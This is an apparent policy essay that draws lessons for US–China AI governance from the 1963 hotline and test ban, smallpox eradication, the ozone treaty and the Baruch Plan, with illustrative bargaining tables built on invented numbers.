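Visions of AI's purpose could also obstruct cooperation by shaping what governments propose. Neither leader is known to have suggested a limit on training, so the talks didn't show whether either government would refuse one. Trump ruled out new guardrails before the September meeting began. His belief in a decisive prize is surely part of the reason, but it is hard to say how large a part. He cited American leadership, and a president who expected AI to be only a very good tool might also have wanted to stay ahead of China. Beijing didn't ask for a limit either, although it has less to lose from one under its own vision. This suggests that a superintelligence vision in Washington isn't the only thing keeping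 limits off the agenda.

Ordinary rivalry, more than different visions of AI's purpose, seems to have slowed the lower levels of cooperation. Chinese commentators suspected that Washington wanted talks because it was losing, and the negotiators had to fit AI into talks that also covered tariffs and chips. Different visions would start to matter if officials tried to define an incident, because they would probably disagree about political content.

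Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they will have to address tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce, which runs out in January. Washington has asked the G20 not to govern AI, so any new commitment would probably have to come from the two leaders alone. Even an agreed list of three or four events that each side must report would be more useful than new wording about guardrails.

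## The 1963 nuclear hotline and test ban

In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about far more than Washington and Beijing do now. Each considered the other's political system a menace, and in October 1962 the discovery of Soviet missiles in Cuba had brought them close to nuclear war. Within ten months they signed one agreement to set up an emergency line between their capitals and another to ban nuclear tests everywhere except underground. When Guterres told the General Assembly that Cold War rivals had learned to manage shared dangers, he was appealing to this kind of history.

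### Twelve hours for one message

During the Cuban missile crisis, President John F. Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had to write to each other through ordinary diplomatic channels. Washington needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode the 3,000-word message in which Khrushchev first proposed a settlement, according to *The Washington-Moscow Hotline* (2012). Before the White House had finished its reply, Moscow sent a second, tougher message, and Kennedy's advisers had to guess which to believe. Both leaders eventually communicated through the news media to save time.

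The idea of a direct line predated the crisis. In 1960 an American magazine editor, Jess Gorkin, published an open letter asking both leaders for one, but US military officers and diplomats reportedly disliked the idea of a president talking to the Russians behind their backs. The Soviet Union proposed better communication between heads of government in July 1962, three months before the crisis, but as part of a plan for general disarmament. Moscow would not separate the proposal from the rest of the plan, according to the official American history that accompanies the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963). Tying better communication to disarmament blocked a measure that both governments could have accepted.

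In December 1962 the United States listed several ways to reduce the risk of accidental war, including a direct line, and said that governments could adopt them together or separately. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) recounts that the Soviet Union surprised Washington by accepting the line in April 1963. Diplomats signed the memorandum on June 20, and the line opened on August 30. The Cuban crisis had frightened both leaders, so they expected to gain more safety from the line, although their ideologies were no closer than before. Separating the line from general disarmament also meant that agreeing to it required much less of them.

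### What the two governments installed

The hotline consisted of teleprinters, machines that type out messages sent by wire, rather than the red telephone of popular imagination. Each government wrote in its own language and left translation to the other. Writing gave leaders time to think before they answered, whereas a telephone call could have led to a hasty reply or a misunderstanding. The main cable ran from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow. A Danish bulldozer operator and a Finnish farmer each cut the cable, so it was sensible to have a radio link through Tangier as a backup.

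The memorandum is a few sentences long, but its technical annex covers who pays for each stretch of cable, how many machines each side supplies, and how the embassies deliver the tapes used to encrypt the messages. Encryption could have been a serious obstacle, because neither government wanted to reveal its codes. They used a Norwegian machine that anyone could buy for about $1,000, so neither had to show the other anything secret. Bucknall and colleagues would consider this the safer kind of cooperation between rivals.

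The two governments did not define what counted as an emergency. The United States had argued in its December 1962 paper that it was neither necessary nor desirable to list in advance every situation in which leaders might use the line. Only in 1971 did the two governments agree on some specific uses, including notice of missile launches that the other side might misread. The channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 will therefore not necessarily fail because it lacks a definition of an AI "incident". But Kennedy and Khrushchev had just lived through the kind of emergency they had in mind, while American and Chinese leaders have not yet been through an AI crisis that could serve as a common example.

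### Reassurance and threats

The line's first major test was the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, in which the superpowers backed opposite sides. When the first Soviet message arrived, Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, discovered that the line ended at the Pentagon and ordered it quickly connected to the White House. Washington and Moscow exchanged twenty messages during the war. The United States used some to explain its fleet's movements in the Mediterranean, so that Soviet commanders would not mistake them for preparations to attack.

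But Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, also used the line to warn of military action and "a grave catastrophe" if Israel didn't stop fighting. President Lyndon Johnson responded by moving the US Sixth Fleet closer to Syria. Miller concludes that at this point the hotline intensified the crisis. In 1971, during the war between India and Pakistan, Henry Kissinger helped draft a hotline message intended to "keep up the pressure" on Moscow. Jimmy Carter later claimed to have sent the harshest message of his presidency over the hotline after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

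The hotline can be useful even when it carries threats, because a threat that arrives quickly and in clear words may be safer than one that a government has to infer from ship movements. These episodes also show why both sides could accept the line so easily, since it left each of them free to say whatever it liked or to say nothing. Washington and Moscow have kept it running since 1963, replacing the teleprinters with fax machines and then, in 2008, with email.

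### Fallout, and the attempt at a full ban

The test ban was harder because it required both governments to give something up. A nuclear explosion in the open air throws radioactive dust into the atmosphere. The wind carries this fallout across borders, rain brings it down on pasture, and some of it ends up in milk. Fallout was a very clear shared hazard because people were exposed whether or not their own government had tested a bomb.

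Not all officials took fallout seriously. In April 1962 Kennedy approved a new series of tests in the Pacific. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that everyone at the meeting except him seemed to think that "radiation in milk was no real problem". The public was more worried, and according to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty*, public concern finally forced governments to negotiate.

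Ending all tests would have removed the fallout, but it would also have put a binding limit on the arms race by making new weapons much harder to develop. Both the United States and the Soviet Union had doubts about a full ban. They and Britain had stopped testing by informal agreement in 1958 while they negotiated in Geneva, and American military chiefs complained that the pause was delaying new weapons. In August 1961 Moscow announced that it was testing again. Semyon Tsarapkin, a Soviet negotiator, explained that the United States was ahead in weapons development and that the Soviet Union could not let it keep that advantage. In terms of the signing condition, he was objecting to the rival's relative gain, R.

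The most persistent dispute was over inspections. Other countries could detect a large explosion in the atmosphere, but the tremor from an underground test could look like a small earthquake. American negotiators therefore wanted the right to send inspectors to the site of a suspicious tremor. Khrushchev said more than three visits a year would amount to spying. The two sides haggled over the number for three years, according to figures in TIME's *Test Ban Chronology* and the State Department's account.

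| Date | American position, inspections a year | Soviet position, inspections a year |
|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | Inspections still required | None |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |
| April 1963 | About 4 (a reported 30 over seven years) | 2 or 3, perhaps to be withdrawn |
| July 1963 | Ready to settle for a ban that needed none | None |

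A misunderstanding made matters worse in the winter of 1962–63. Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy on December 19 to accept what he took to be an American offer of two to four inspections a year. Arthur Dean, the chief American negotiator, insisted that he had told a Soviet deputy minister eight to ten. Their conversations had been informal, with no interpreter. The letter was a real concession because it ended what the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* calls absolute Soviet opposition to inspections, but Khrushchev then found that the Americans wanted more.

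At a meeting in September 1962, scientists from both countries had endorsed a way around the problem: sealed automatic earthquake detectors, known as "black boxes", which could record tremors inside a country without foreign inspectors. Khrushchev welcomed the idea, but Kennedy replied that his experts would need many more than the two or three stations on offer. Agreement among scientists helped define the technical options, as it has with AI, but did not settle how much uncertainty each government would tolerate.

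Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban* reports that by April 1963 the West wanted a little over four inspections a year, a figure it attributes to reliable sources. Moscow had offered up to three. If that figure is correct, the gap was surprisingly small, and governments that badly wanted a full ban could have closed it. Soviet secrecy probably helped prevent this, as did the wish of weapons scientists and officers on both sides to continue testing. Some of the bargaining was also for show. In 1962 Kennedy considered supporting a British plan with fewer inspections so that the Soviet Union would take the blame for rejecting it, as he was fairly sure it would.

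The dispute also shows that the signing condition omits the risks of verification itself. In the hypothetical negotiation, better verification reduced a state's exposure to cheating and had no drawbacks. In 1963, however, Soviet leaders saw the inspections that would have reassured the United States as a danger, because inspectors looking for a bomb test might see other military secrets. AI developers and their governments would have similar reasons to keep foreign experts away from their data centres.

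### Kennedy's case for dealing with an enemy

Kennedy announced the final round of talks in his *American University Commencement Address* (1963) on June 10. He argued that total war would destroy both the United States and the Soviet Union within a day, and that "the two strongest powers are the two in the most danger of devastation". He didn't claim that they wanted the same kind of world. He called communism "profoundly repugnant" and blamed the Communist effort to impose its system on others for most of the world's tension.

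Kennedy concluded that even the most hostile nations would keep the treaty obligations that were in their own interest, "and only those treaty obligations". This is close to Rawls's modus vivendi. Kennedy also promised not to resume testing in the atmosphere unless another country did. This promise required no Soviet signature, and he gave up little by making it because American testers could continue underground.

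The speech is the best short statement of the view that a common danger can make up for the lack of a common purpose, but it has a weakness as evidence about AI. Although the superpowers disagreed about property, religion and elections, they wanted nuclear weapons for much the same reasons, which were to deter an attack and to avoid falling behind. The events of 1963 are therefore stronger evidence that enemies can make agreements than that different visions of a technology don't matter.

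### A ban without inspectors

American officials had been considering a limited ban since at least June 1961, when the US ambassador in Moscow suggested renewing an old proposal to stop tests only in the atmosphere and under the sea. In August 1962 Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, offered Moscow a choice between a full ban with inspections and a limited one without them. The Soviet Union turned both down at the time.

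When the talks opened in Moscow on July 15, 1963, Khrushchev ruled out all inspections, including the two or three he had previously accepted. The negotiators turned to the limited draft, which covered tests in the atmosphere, outer space and the sea. As the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains, leaving out underground tests removed the need for the inspections that worried the Kremlin. Each side could use its own instruments to watch for violations from outside the other's territory.

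The two sides still disagreed over two American demands for the text, which were to allow peaceful nuclear explosions, for instance to dig canals, and to include a right to withdraw from the treaty. On July 17 the Americans gave up the first in return for the second. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, had also been asking for a non-aggression pact, but agreed not to make the test ban depend on it. The American envoy, Averell Harriman, stopped pressing for an agreement on the spread of nuclear weapons when the Soviet side showed no interest. The negotiators initialled the treaty on July 25, ten days after they had started. As with the hotline, they succeeded after both sides had dropped their other demands.

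The three foreign ministers signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on August 5. The US Senate approved it in September by 80 votes to 19, after the administration assured the military chiefs that the treaty would not prevent them from using nuclear weapons in a war.

The treaty did not stop the two superpowers from developing new nuclear weapons. Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)* notes that a country could still test underground as long as no radioactive debris left its territory. In the same month as the signing, the US Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission began preparing a series of more powerful underground tests. Both superpowers carried out more tests after 1963 than before. The treaty protected public health by ending the largest sources of fallout, but it did little to limit the arms race. The two governments had agreed to address the fallout that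 crossed borders while remaining free to compete in developing weapons.

### Why China refused

China and France did not sign the test ban treaty. France, an American ally, had tested its first bomb in 1960 and was building an independent arsenal. China had not yet tested one. Its ally, the Soviet Union, had promised in 1957 to help it develop a bomb, but by China's account, the Soviets cancelled the agreement in June 1959 and refused to supply a sample weapon.

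While the test ban was under negotiation, China sent Moscow several memoranda warning it not to infringe China's "sovereign rights" by accepting obligations on its behalf. Sinha (1964), in *Brief Analysis of the propagandist statements on disarmament and nuclear-free zone*, written for India's foreign ministry, sorts the Chinese objections into three:

- The existing nuclear powers had set up a monopoly.
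- They were using the danger of proliferation as an excuse to "manacle" China.
- Socialist countries could not rely on one socialist state's bombs for their protection.

In a statement of July 31, 1963, quoted by Taiwan Today, Beijing accused the three powers of trying to "bind the hands" of countries under nuclear threat. It also objected that the treaty separated tests from the weapons themselves, and so made it legitimate for the three to keep making and stockpiling bombs. China instead proposed destroying all nuclear weapons. The first steps, listed in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction of Nuclear Weapons*, included closing all foreign military bases and ending all nuclear tests, even underground ones.

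Sinha dismissed the counter-proposal as a tactic to justify building a Chinese bomb. India had fought a border war with China the year before, so its officials were not neutral, but the evidence supports him. In October 1963, China's foreign minister, Chen Yi, told Japanese journalists that nuclear weapons were "a mark of a first-class power" and that tests were necessary for China's prestige. A year later, China exploded its first bomb in the atmosphere and, in a statement the same day, called the treaty "a big fraud" (Wilson Center, 1964).

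China's complaint about the test ban was self-interested, but it had merit. The United States and the Soviet Union had already learned a great deal from their atmospheric tests and could continue testing underground, while a newcomer that signed would have had to start with underground tests, which were more difficult. The Soviet government didn't address this unfairness in its reply. In August 1963, according to Papers Past's *China's Economy Not Ready For Atom Bombs*, it said that two or three bombs would solve nothing for China and would exhaust its economy.

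Ideology does not explain which states signed the test ban. The communist Soviet Union signed with two capitalist powers, while communist China and capitalist France stayed out. The two groups differed in how much they still needed atmospheric tests and whether they were willing to depend on a larger ally. This is strong evidence that a sovereignty vision can block a binding limit, at least for a state that believes the limit would make its dependence permanent. Any cap on AI training that the leading countries wrote for themselves would invite the same objection from India or the United Arab Emirates, and possibly from China again.

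### "A nuclear war cannot be won"

At their first meeting, in Geneva in November 1985, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, including China, affirmed this in January 2022. On November 19, 2026, Xi, Trump and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, repeated it after meeting in Shenzhen. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) includes it in the last of four points, after those on UN reform, refined petroleum and the International Criminal Court. The three leaders also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but gave no date.

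Cooperation has not always followed the sentence. Two years after Geneva, Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles and to allow inspections on each other's soil, which Khrushchev had refused. Weeks after the 2022 version, Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and Washington broke off its talks with Moscow on nuclear stability. The 2026 declaration contains no steps towards limiting arsenals or managing nuclear risks, as the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) points out. On the morning of the summit, Trump complained that China was "going hot and heavy on building nuclear weapons".

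Even so, the AI talks lack anything like that sentence, in which leaders with opposed aims publicly accepted that neither side can win a nuclear war. Trump has said that the AI race can be won, and the declaration doesn't mention AI. The comparison is inexact, because a war differs from a technological race, and Reagan and Gorbachev continued the arms race. But no sane leader has a reason to want a nuclear war, whereas a government that expects a permanent victory from AI has a reason to avoid limits on it. Here the American vision of AI does seem to be an obstacle in its own right.

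### How far the comparison with AI holds

The hotline is the closest precedent for an AI incident channel, because both are meant to stop a government from mistaking an accident for an attack. Miller notes that governments have already extended the idea to computer networks, with a US–Russia line in 2013 and a US–China line on cybercrime in 2016.

A better model for AI may be the line that American and Russian air commanders used to keep their aircraft apart over Syria. On some days they used it ten or twelve times. Incidents with AI agents will probably be frequent and technical too, and most won't need a president's involvement. Engineers who talk every week would also be more likely to answer in a crisis.

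The two governments could move faster. The 1963 hotline opened 71 days after the signing. By December 5, 2026, 71 days after the White House announced the AI channel, neither government had publicly named an office to run it.

Some analysts doubt that such lines help much between enemies. Miller quotes Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings, who warned in a 2020 article about a US–China crisis line that hotlines can be "vehicles for propaganda and deception". Patricia Lewis and colleagues at Chatham House argued in 2014 that hotlines work only if each side trusts the other to want the crisis to end. Johnson and Kosygin hardly trusted each other in 1967, but both wanted to stay out of the war. The US and Chinese governments probably also want to avoid war.

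The test ban is a much weaker precedent. In 1963 governments owned all the bombs and ordered all the tests, whereas private companies build the most powerful AI models. Three governments could negotiate the treaty because very few others were able to test. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the knowledge needed to build capable AI is already widespread, so restricting it would require unprecedented coordination between states. Training runs are also harder to detect from outside a country because they leave no fallout for aircraft to collect. Mauricio Baker was more hopeful in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), concluding that, with enough preparation, verifying an agreement on AI chips need not be harder than nuclear arms verification has been. But Baker's comparison depends on access to the hardware, and the negotiators of 1963 failed to agree on comparable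 access.

Governments could still copy the way those negotiators narrowed the problem. A limited AI agreement might forbid companies to test hacking agents on machines connected to the open internet, where a mistake can reach another country. Foreign victims would notice at least some violations without inspecting anyone's laboratory, although they might struggle to prove whose agent was responsible. The agreement would not restrict what companies train, so Washington would have less reason to refuse it, but it would also do nothing about a model that its own developers could no longer control.

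## Smallpox eradication and the ozone treaty

The 1963 test ban left both superpowers free to continue testing underground. The campaign against smallpox needed no such exception, since vaccinating people in Asia and Africa took nothing away from either superpower. The treaty to protect the ozone layer did require countries to give something up, and China and India at first refused to join because they wanted the refrigeration that the harmful chemicals made possible. They later joined without changing their goals, so the treaty is a more useful precedent than the smallpox campaign for governments that want different things from AI.

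### A Soviet proposal and an American change of mind

The most common form of smallpox killed about a third of the people who caught it. In 1953 the head of the World Health Organization (WHO) proposed eradicating the disease. The Science History Institute's *Political Ills* recounts that the United States thought the project too expensive and complicated, while the Soviet Union had left the WHO in protest and said nothing.

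When Soviet delegates returned to the WHO's annual assembly in May 1958, Viktor Zhdanov, the deputy health minister, proposed a worldwide campaign to eradicate smallpox. According to Manela's *A Pox on Your Narrative*, the reasons were practical. The Soviet Union had ended the spread of smallpox at home by 1936, but travellers from countries such as Iran and Afghanistan still brought in hundreds of cases a year. A single global campaign would cost less than vaccinating every population forever. The Soviet government promised 25 million doses a year of freeze-dried vaccine, which stays effective in hot climates.

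The Americans were unenthusiastic because they were already paying for a global campaign against malaria in which the Soviet Union had no role, and Moscow was trying to take the lead in international health. The assembly adopted the goal in 1959 but set aside no special funds. For several years the programme had one medical officer in Geneva and four staff in the field. In terms of the signing condition, the United States had almost nothing to give up (B) and little to fear from Soviet cheating (C), but it didn't want its rival to get the credit. This small relative gain (R) helped delay serious work on a disease that was killing well over a million people a year.

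President Lyndon Johnson reversed the policy in May 1965, promising to work with other countries to make smallpox "a thing of the past by 1975". By then the malaria campaign was failing, partly because mosquitoes had become resistant to the insecticide DDT, and many American experts thought smallpox would be easier to eradicate. The war in Vietnam was also damaging America's reputation in poorer countries, and eradicating smallpox offered a cheap way to repair it. Johnson's officials presented such health programmes to foreign audiences as a way to rise above the Cold War, while defending them at home as a way to win it.

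CSIS's *Smallpox Eradication* likewise concludes that the Cold War first prevented the two superpowers from working together and then became a major reason for them to do so. Neither had to accept the other's reasons, so their cooperation was a successful example of what Sunstein calls an incompletely theorised agreement.

### Who paid and who supplied the vaccine

The WHO began a properly funded campaign in 1967. The figures below come from *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980* and *Lessons and Benefits*, two chapters of the WHO's own history.

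| Source of support, 1967–79 | Estimated value |
|---|---|
| Countries where smallpox was endemic | About $200 million |
| WHO regular budget | $33.6 million |
| United States | $25.0 million |
| Sweden | $15.7 million |
| Soviet Union | $8.8 million |
| All other outside donors | $17.5 million |

The Soviet figure is misleadingly low because accountants valued donated vaccine at an average of $17 per thousand doses, though that many cost industrialised countries about $30 to $40 to make. Between 1958 and 1979 the Soviet Union gave more than 1.4 billion doses, compared with about 190 million from the United States. At $30 to $40 per thousand, the Soviet doses would have cost between $42 million and $56 million, more than everything the United States gave from 1967 onwards.

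The two governments worked together as well as sending supplies separately. The Soviets first objected when the WHO chose an American, Donald Henderson, to run the campaign, since the campaign had been their idea. Henderson was careful to credit them for it and dealt with defects in their vaccine privately. Laboratories in Moscow and Atlanta shared the analysis of samples from the field. None of this required either country to reveal much of military value.

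Countries also accepted foreign inspection on a scale that Khrushchev had refused for nuclear tests. Twenty-two international commissions visited 63 countries to confirm that smallpox was gone. Members of the commission that went to Indonesia in 1974 were told they could go anywhere, see any record and question anyone. Checking was necessary because a few governments had hidden outbreaks. Governments could allow these inspections without exposing their weapons, since the inspectors were looking for sick people in villages.

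The last natural case of smallpox occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the WHO declared the world free of the disease in May 1980. The campaign cost about $300 million over 13 years, whereas smallpox had cost the world more than $1.35 billion a year. According to a 1985 estimate in *Lessons and Benefits*, every 26 days the United States saves as much as it contributed to the campaign.

Even so, the campaign was nearly always short of money. In February 1976, when Ethiopia was the only country with known cases, Henderson warned that funds for work there would run out in April or May. Many donors doubted that anyone could eradicate a disease after the campaign against malaria had failed, and each could hope that others would pay. The common danger was enough for rivals to agree on a goal, but governments did not reliably fund it.

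The nearest equivalent in AI would be a joint effort to repair security flaws in software that every country uses. One country's repair protects the others, and nobody has to slow down AI development. The comparison is imperfect because intelligence agencies sometimes want to keep a flaw secret to exploit it.

### Why China and India refused the first ozone treaty

The ozone layer, high in the atmosphere, blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and foam, were destroying it. The evidence remained inconclusive until British scientists reported in 1985 that ozone over Antarctica was falling sharply every spring.

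Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. The original text, published in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), required industrialised countries to freeze their use of the main CFCs at 1986 levels and then halve it by the end of the 1990s. A developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs a head could delay each step by ten years and increase its use up to that level in the meantime.

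The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Members had to stop importing CFCs from them within a year of the treaty taking effect. They were also to list products containing CFCs and ban those imports, and to consider banning goods made using CFCs but not containing them. A non-member could avoid these import bans by showing that it was following the treaty's rules. The restrictions made staying out more expensive and made it harder for companies to move their factories to a non-member and sell the products back to members.

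China and India still refused to join. Pfluger (2010), in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, explains that both wanted richer countries to pay the extra costs of giving up CFCs. Industrialised countries had less than a quarter of the world's people but used 88% of the CFCs. China and India used very little, but their demand was rising fast, and by 1989 they had sixteen CFC factories between them.

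Chinese officials did not dispute the danger. A spokesman for the environmental agency said that if the ozone layer broke down, the Chinese would suffer most because there were so many of them. But he added that "the call for modernization is so irresistible" that China would go on making the chemicals. India further objected that it might come to depend on substitutes it could not produce itself. Critics there called this "green imperialism". China's main concern resembles a productivity vision of AI, and India's further objection resembles a sovereignty vision.

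The ten-year delay gave China and India no help with the cost of new equipment. If China, India, Indonesia and Brazil used all the growth the treaty allowed them, the projected increase would be as large as the world's CFC production in 1986. Industrialised countries therefore had a selfish reason to offer more.

### What changed in London

They did so at a meeting in London in June 1990. The UN Environment Programme's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) sets out the bargain. Industrialised countries would stop using the main CFCs by 2000, and developing countries would have ten more years. In return, industrialised countries created a Multilateral Fund to pay the "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra expense of complying with the treaty, including converting factories, buying patents and retraining workers.

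The fund was to have $160 million for 1991 to 1993, and up to $80 million more if other countries joined the treaty. The United States was to contribute a quarter of the original sum, or $13.3 million a year, and the Soviet Union $6.3 million a year. Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher offered at least $9 million from Britain, rising to $15 million if other major consumers joined.

Three other changes met concerns about dependence and broken promises:

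- Members had to take "every practicable step" to transfer the best substitutes and related technology to developing countries on fair terms.
- Developing countries got half of the 14 seats on the fund's executive committee, and no decision could pass against a majority of them.
- A developing country that couldn't comply because the money or technology had not arrived could report this, and would not face the treaty's compliance procedure while the other members decided what to do.

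India's delegate said the new text met many of her country's concerns, and China's delegate promised to recommend joining. That August, India's government told parliament that joining would cost it nothing, because the fund was expected to pay for the switch to safer technologies (Rajya Sabha (1990)). It admitted that manufacturers and users might face some expense. China joined on June 14, 1991 and India on June 19, 1992, according to UNEP's *Status of ratification, accession, acceptance or approval of the agreements* (2010). By 2010 the treaty had 196 members.

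### Delay and payment in the signing condition

The signing condition shows how these terms could lead a state to sign when it would otherwise refuse. In this example, again with invented numbers, a poorer state expects a safety gain of 3 from joining, and R and C together come to 1. B is what the state loses by signing compared with staying out, so trade restrictions lower B by making staying out worse.

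| Terms offered | Expected gain | B | R + C | Signs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same rules as rich countries | 3 | 10 | 1 | No |
| A ten-year delay | 3 | 6 | 1 | No |
| Delay, with trade restrictions on outsiders | 3 | 4 | 1 | No |
| Delay, trade restrictions and a payment worth 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| The same, but the state expects only a third of the payment | 3 | 3 | 1 | No |

The state wants economic growth and fears ozone loss just as much when it signs as when it refuses. The only difference is the cost of joining. Delay lowers that cost because the state can use its existing factories for longer and substitutes usually become cheaper. The payment covers most of the remaining cost.

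In this example, full payment without the trade restrictions would have left B at 3, and the state would have stayed out. Pfluger thinks the payments mattered most to China and India but the threat of sanctions also counted. Because both applied at the same time, it is hard to say how much each contributed. Growing alarm may have helped as well, since scientists were finding that the ozone layer was thinning faster than expected. But China had recognised the danger before it joined, and it demanded money and technology.

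A state has good reason to refuse a treaty if it doubts the promised money will arrive, and here the doubt was justified. UNEP's *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1991) records that the fund had received only $12.7 million by June 1991, against about $53 million pledged for that year. The Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth complained in *The phase continues* (1995) that India had received just over $10 million of an expected $2 billion. India also faced a proposal to ban its exports of ozone-depleting chemicals to other developing countries. It stayed in the treaty anyway, perhaps because leaving would have meant losing both the fund and access to members' markets.

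### Whether the same conditions hold for AI

One major contributor in London said that the fund should not be a model for other negotiations, but Malaysia's delegate said a year later that it could well be one. Pfluger agrees with the contributor and considers the ozone problem unlikely to recur in the same form. People who doubt the comparison with AI have four main reasons, some stronger than others.

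First, CFCs had substitutes. People wanted them only for uses such as refrigeration, and other gases could also keep food cold. Some good substitutes were not yet available in 1987, and some early ones also damaged the ozone layer, but several governments reported in London that firm deadlines had encouraged industry to find better ones. A well-tested AI model of moderate ability may be an adequate substitute for the most powerful one if a government wants AI to run hospitals and factories, but a government that wants superintelligence has no substitute for it.

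The second reason is that few companies produced CFCs, although many businesses used them. About two-thirds of India's users were small or informal firms, and the government hardly knew where to find them. The treaty could still work because it controlled production and trade. AI is similar in that only a few companies can train the most advanced models. But a company has to manufacture every kilogram of CFC, whereas anyone can copy a downloadable model for almost nothing. Controls on producers could therefore limit training, but they would do little to limit the spread of models already released.

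Governments signed the ozone treaty in 1987, before the international assessment of 1988 and 1989 confirmed that CFCs were causing the losses over Antarctica, so the lack of firm science on AI is a weaker objection to the comparison than it seems. They started with a modest cut, required an expert review at least every four years from 1990, and allowed a two-thirds majority to tighten existing limits for everyone. AI negotiators could do the same, though they would need reviews every few months. However, the ozone negotiators had a measurement that any country could check. Testers can make a comparable check for cyberattacks by seeing whether an AI model breaks into a network. Nobody can yet measure the probability of losing control of AI in the same way, and Trump could dismiss that danger as a hoax more easily than he could dismiss a satellite map of ozone loss.

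The fourth reason is that the benefits were large compared with the costs. People who expect AI to cause a catastrophe would say the benefits of cooperating on AI are even larger relative to the costs, but governments that expect great wealth from AI also put the costs much higher. Those costs are harder to estimate, too, because the ozone negotiators could at least work out the price of converting a factory, while no one can reliably estimate the value of an AI breakthrough that restrictions prevent.

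A fifth difference, which may matter more than these four, is that no government expected to gain lasting power over its rivals by making the most CFCs. In the hypothetical talks on an AI training limit, the productivity-minded state's costs exceeded its gains by 2, and the superintelligence-seeking state's by 60. A fund could cover the first gap, but it is hard to imagine anyone covering the second, because a state that believes the winner takes everything would want compensation for all of it. A delay would not help either, since such a state would use the extra years to try to win.

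### What payment and delay could look like

Paying countries and giving them more time to comply is thus most promising for those that mainly want to use AI, or to avoid depending on others for it. An AI fund could copy the rule on incremental costs and pay only the expenses that a safety agreement adds, such as training auditors, equipping a national testing laboratory and running an office that receives incident reports. The fund would address the complaint that Malawi's minister made at the UN. Unlike China's current offer of training places, the money would depend on safety commitments.

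Many governments would also want computing power. The ozone fund could pay for equipment to make CFC substitutes without helping a country make more CFCs. But advanced chips help a country train the models that a limit is meant to restrict, so compensating a rival with chips would raise R. Donors could instead offer computing time in data centres they control, or free access to tested models for medicine and farming. But India objected to this kind of dependence in 1990, and it accepted the ozone treaty only after other countries had promised to transfer the technology. A reasonable compromise might be to transfer enough chips to run models but too few to train the largest ones.

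An AI grace period would need a ceiling, like the ozone treaty's limit of 0.3 kilograms per person. For example, a country with little computing power could have five years to introduce audits of AI in hospitals and banks, provided that nobody trained a model above the agreed limit there during that time. Without a ceiling, companies could move their riskiest projects to countries with more time. Negotiators would also have to decide which countries qualify. China counted as a developing country under the ozone treaty, but the United States would be unlikely to accept the same treatment in an AI agreement because China has the second-largest share of AI computing power.

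CFCs do their damage over decades, so a few more years of production in poorer countries was tolerable. But a dangerous AI model can spread around the world in a day, so rules against releasing one, and the duty to report serious accidents, would have to apply to every member from the beginning. The fund would also have to start paying for help immediately.

An AI safety agreement could restrict trade as the 1987 ozone treaty did, exempting any country that followed the rules. Members might sell advanced chips freely to one another and refuse to buy AI services from countries that ignored the agreement. This would give the United Arab Emirates, which has already accepted security conditions in exchange for American chips, a strong reason to join. It would work less well against the United States or China, because each is too important a supplier or market for most other countries to boycott.

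Most poorer countries would also have less bargaining power than China and India had in 1990. China and India could have undone everyone else's efforts by building more CFC factories, and rich countries paid partly to prevent that. Malawi, for example, cannot threaten to train a dangerous model. Its best argument is that criminals can run a downloaded model from any country, so rich countries are safer if every government can detect and report misuse.

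## The Baruch Plan and the Biological Weapons Convention

Governments agreed on the ozone treaty and mostly kept it, but two other attempts to control a dangerous technology went badly. In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on international control of atomic energy, and an arms race followed. In 1972 they agreed to ban biological weapons, but the Soviet Union secretly broke the ban on an enormous scale.

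### What the United States offered in 1946

Bernard Baruch represented the United States on the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission. On June 14, 1946, in the speech reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he proposed an international authority that would own or manage every atomic activity dangerous to world security. It would license and inspect the rest, and it alone could research atomic explosives. Once this system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had. Anyone who broke the rules would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", which no great power could veto.

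The idea of international ownership came from a group of advisers that included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, write that the group concluded that inspection alone would fail. Much of the work needed for atomic power is also needed for a bomb, so inspectors would have to guess what a government intended. If an international authority alone could lawfully run dangerous plants, any such plant in national hands would be a violation, whatever its stated purpose. The advisers also wanted to spread the authority's plants across several countries, so that no single country would end up with all of them if the system collapsed.

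Baruch toughened the proposal by adding the punishments and the ban on vetoes. Even so, the only country with atomic bombs was offering to give them up, and Zaidi and Dafoe find it amazing that the debate got as far as it did.

### Who would go first

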